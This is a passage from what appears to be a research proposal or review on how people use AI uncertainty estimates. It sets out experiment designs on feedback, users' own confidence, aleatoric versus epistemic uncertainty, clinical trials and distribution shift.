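The study would mainly test whether feedback improves accuracy more among people who see the estimate. Detecting a three-point difference between two gains takes about twice as many people per group as detecting a single three-point gain, or roughly 2,100 in total under the earlier assumptions. If discrimination loss fell equally with and without the estimate, people would be learning about the task or the model in general rather than learning to read the model's confidence.

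Another group could receive the outcomes one session late, since ward managers and loan officers also learn outcomes after a delay. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help less when it is delayed or noisy, so a benefit that appeared only with immediate feedback would be of little use to a bank.

Only 11 of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed observed people beyond a single episode. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used a decision aid in their daily work, and compared a baseline design with three others. In two of the three, drivers reported less trust than with the baseline (3.08 and 2.77, compared with 3.16) but relied on the aid much more (0.59 in both, compared with 0.32). Researchers who ran a long study with only a trust questionnaire would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how much drivers relied on the aid.

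### The person's own uncertainty

In the income experiment by Papantonis and Belle, people's own confidence affected their reliance more than three times as much as the model's confidence did. Reliance was only 2.4% higher on average when the model was confident, but the difference was 9.8% in the group that saw the model's confidence without further information.

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) offers a simple procedure for collecting this information. Participants predicted someone's income and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. They then saw the AI's suggestion, with or without its confidence, and made a final decision. Participants were told to switch to the other answer if they felt less than 50% sure.

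Asking people for a first answer could change their behaviour. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting re-arrest in which some participants gave their own judgement before seeing the model's. These participants had lower reliance loss and slightly higher discrimination loss than people who saw the model's answer from the start. A study of human uncertainty should therefore compare three groups: people who are never asked for their confidence, people who rate it first, and people who rate it first and then see a model estimate adjusted for their rating.

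Measuring accuracy would show whether the adjustment is worthwhile. Researchers should also calculate the rational benchmark twice, once with people's confidence ratings and once without them. If the ratings didn't raise the benchmark, they would add no information beyond the model's estimate and the two answers, and collecting them would waste officers' time. If the benchmark rose but people's decisions didn't improve, the bank would do better to combine the two judgements by formula.

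### Showing two kinds of uncertainty

Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is useful only if people should respond differently to each, so an experiment has to offer them different responses. Suppose a loan officer can decide at once, request an employment contract, or consult a colleague who knows unfamiliar types of borrower. She earns ten points for a right decision and loses one for each kind of help she uses. The contract raises her chance of being right from 60% to 80%, but only when information is missing from the application. The colleague raises it by the same amount, but only when the model was trained on few similar applicants.

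The right kind of help gains one point on average and the wrong kind loses one. If the two situations are equally common and nothing else distinguishes them, an officer who sees only a total of 60% can't do better on average by seeking help than by deciding at once. An ideal user who sees separate estimates would gain an average of one point per case. Researchers would compare people who see the total, people who see both parts, and people who see both parts with randomly assigned labels. If the group with correct labels neither chose the right kind of help more often nor earned more points than the other groups, the distinction would be of no practical use to them, at least in that format.

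The first studies would best use artificial cases in which researchers know how much epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty there is. Different methods split the uncertainty in real data differently, so if a study with real data failed, either the method or the display could be the cause. Devic and colleagues cite work by Vazhentsev and colleagues in which methods that capture only epistemic uncertainty did worse at choosing which questions to leave unanswered when a task also contained aleatoric uncertainty.

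Professionals seem to find the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty meaningful. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) gave clinicians one scenario of each kind without naming the kinds. 59.8% said the two required fundamentally different approaches to reviewing the case, while 22.7% said they would treat both the same way. In the aleatoric scenario, 71.0% wanted a summary of competing options and 15.3% wanted the system to abstain. In the epistemic scenario, the figures were 36.9% and 46.9%. But these are stated preferences, and people often prefer displays that don't help them.

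### Professionals and consequential decisions

Results from online workers may not carry over to experts. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies which found that teams almost never achieved full complementarity, and that users' expertise strongly affected the outcome.

Few hospitals could recruit 262 radiologists for each group, as the sample sizes above require. A crossover trial, in which every clinician works both with and without the estimate, needs far fewer people because differences in skill between clinicians largely cancel out. If the estimate helped everyone about equally, 20 clinicians could make the 3,550 decisions needed per condition by each reading about 178 cases with the estimate and 178 without it. The two sets of cases would have to be different but comparable, and read in random order, so that clinicians couldn't remember their earlier answers.

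Rare diseases make this much harder. At the cancer rate in the English screening data, 3,550 mammograms would include about 57 cancers, too few to detect a small improvement in how many the radiologists find. Adding cancers to the sample would help, but it might make radiologists more suspicious than they are in ordinary work. Researchers could first test recorded cases with extra cancers included, then run a much larger trial on new patients only if the result is promising. Only the first test should include the shuffled-estimate group, because it would be unethical to show doctors random probabilities for people they are treating.

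The main measure should weight mistakes by their harm, and the trial should also record time and extra tests. If a display reduced missed cancers only because doctors ordered more scans, it would need to be compared with telling them to order more scans. If serious errors didn't fall for a given number of tests and minutes, the case for showing the estimate would be weak even if doctors liked it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a partly similar design for fact-checking, in which participants work under a time limit, can choose to do more research, and report which information they based each decision on.

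That design also varies the AI's certainty independently of whether the AI is right, which helps researchers see how people react to confident mistakes. A trial of usefulness, however, should not include equal numbers of each combination, because the AI would then be right no more often when its certainty was high than when it was low, and every participant would in effect see a shuffled estimate.

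### Distribution shift during use

Calibrated estimates may be most dangerous when the cases change and the estimates stop being calibrated. People who have learned over months that estimates of 90% are right 90% of the time have good reason to keep believing them. Guo and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Liu, Lai and Tan on cases that differ from a model's training data. A separate question is what happens when the shift comes partway through, after people have formed habits.

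In one study, participants would make 100 decisions with a well-calibrated model. The type of case would then change without warning, so that predictions marked 90% were right only 70% of the time. One group would see the outdated percentages, one would see percentages from a method that adjusts for unfamiliar cases, and one would see only the predictions. For each display, a comparison group would continue with the original type of case. Researchers would measure how much accuracy falls after the change and how many decisions people make before they rely on the model less.

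A participant who gets feedback could notice fairly quickly that the model is no longer calibrated. Of 20 predictions marked 90%, about six would now be wrong, and a calibrated model would get six or more wrong only about 1% of the time. But if only a fifth of cases are marked 90%, the participant needs about 100 outcomes to see 20 of them. Half the participants should therefore receive no outcomes after the change, to mimic the conditions at a screening centre that waits years to learn who had cancer.

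If people shown outdated percentages lost more accuracy than people shown only predictions, that would be a strong reason not to show estimates where nobody can check their calibration often. There is only slight evidence that this could happen. Lukassen and colleagues found that written explanations made their language-model judges worse at flagging predictions for inputs unlike the training data. The explanations made odd inputs sound reasonable, and an outdated estimate of 90% could reassure a loan officer in the same way.
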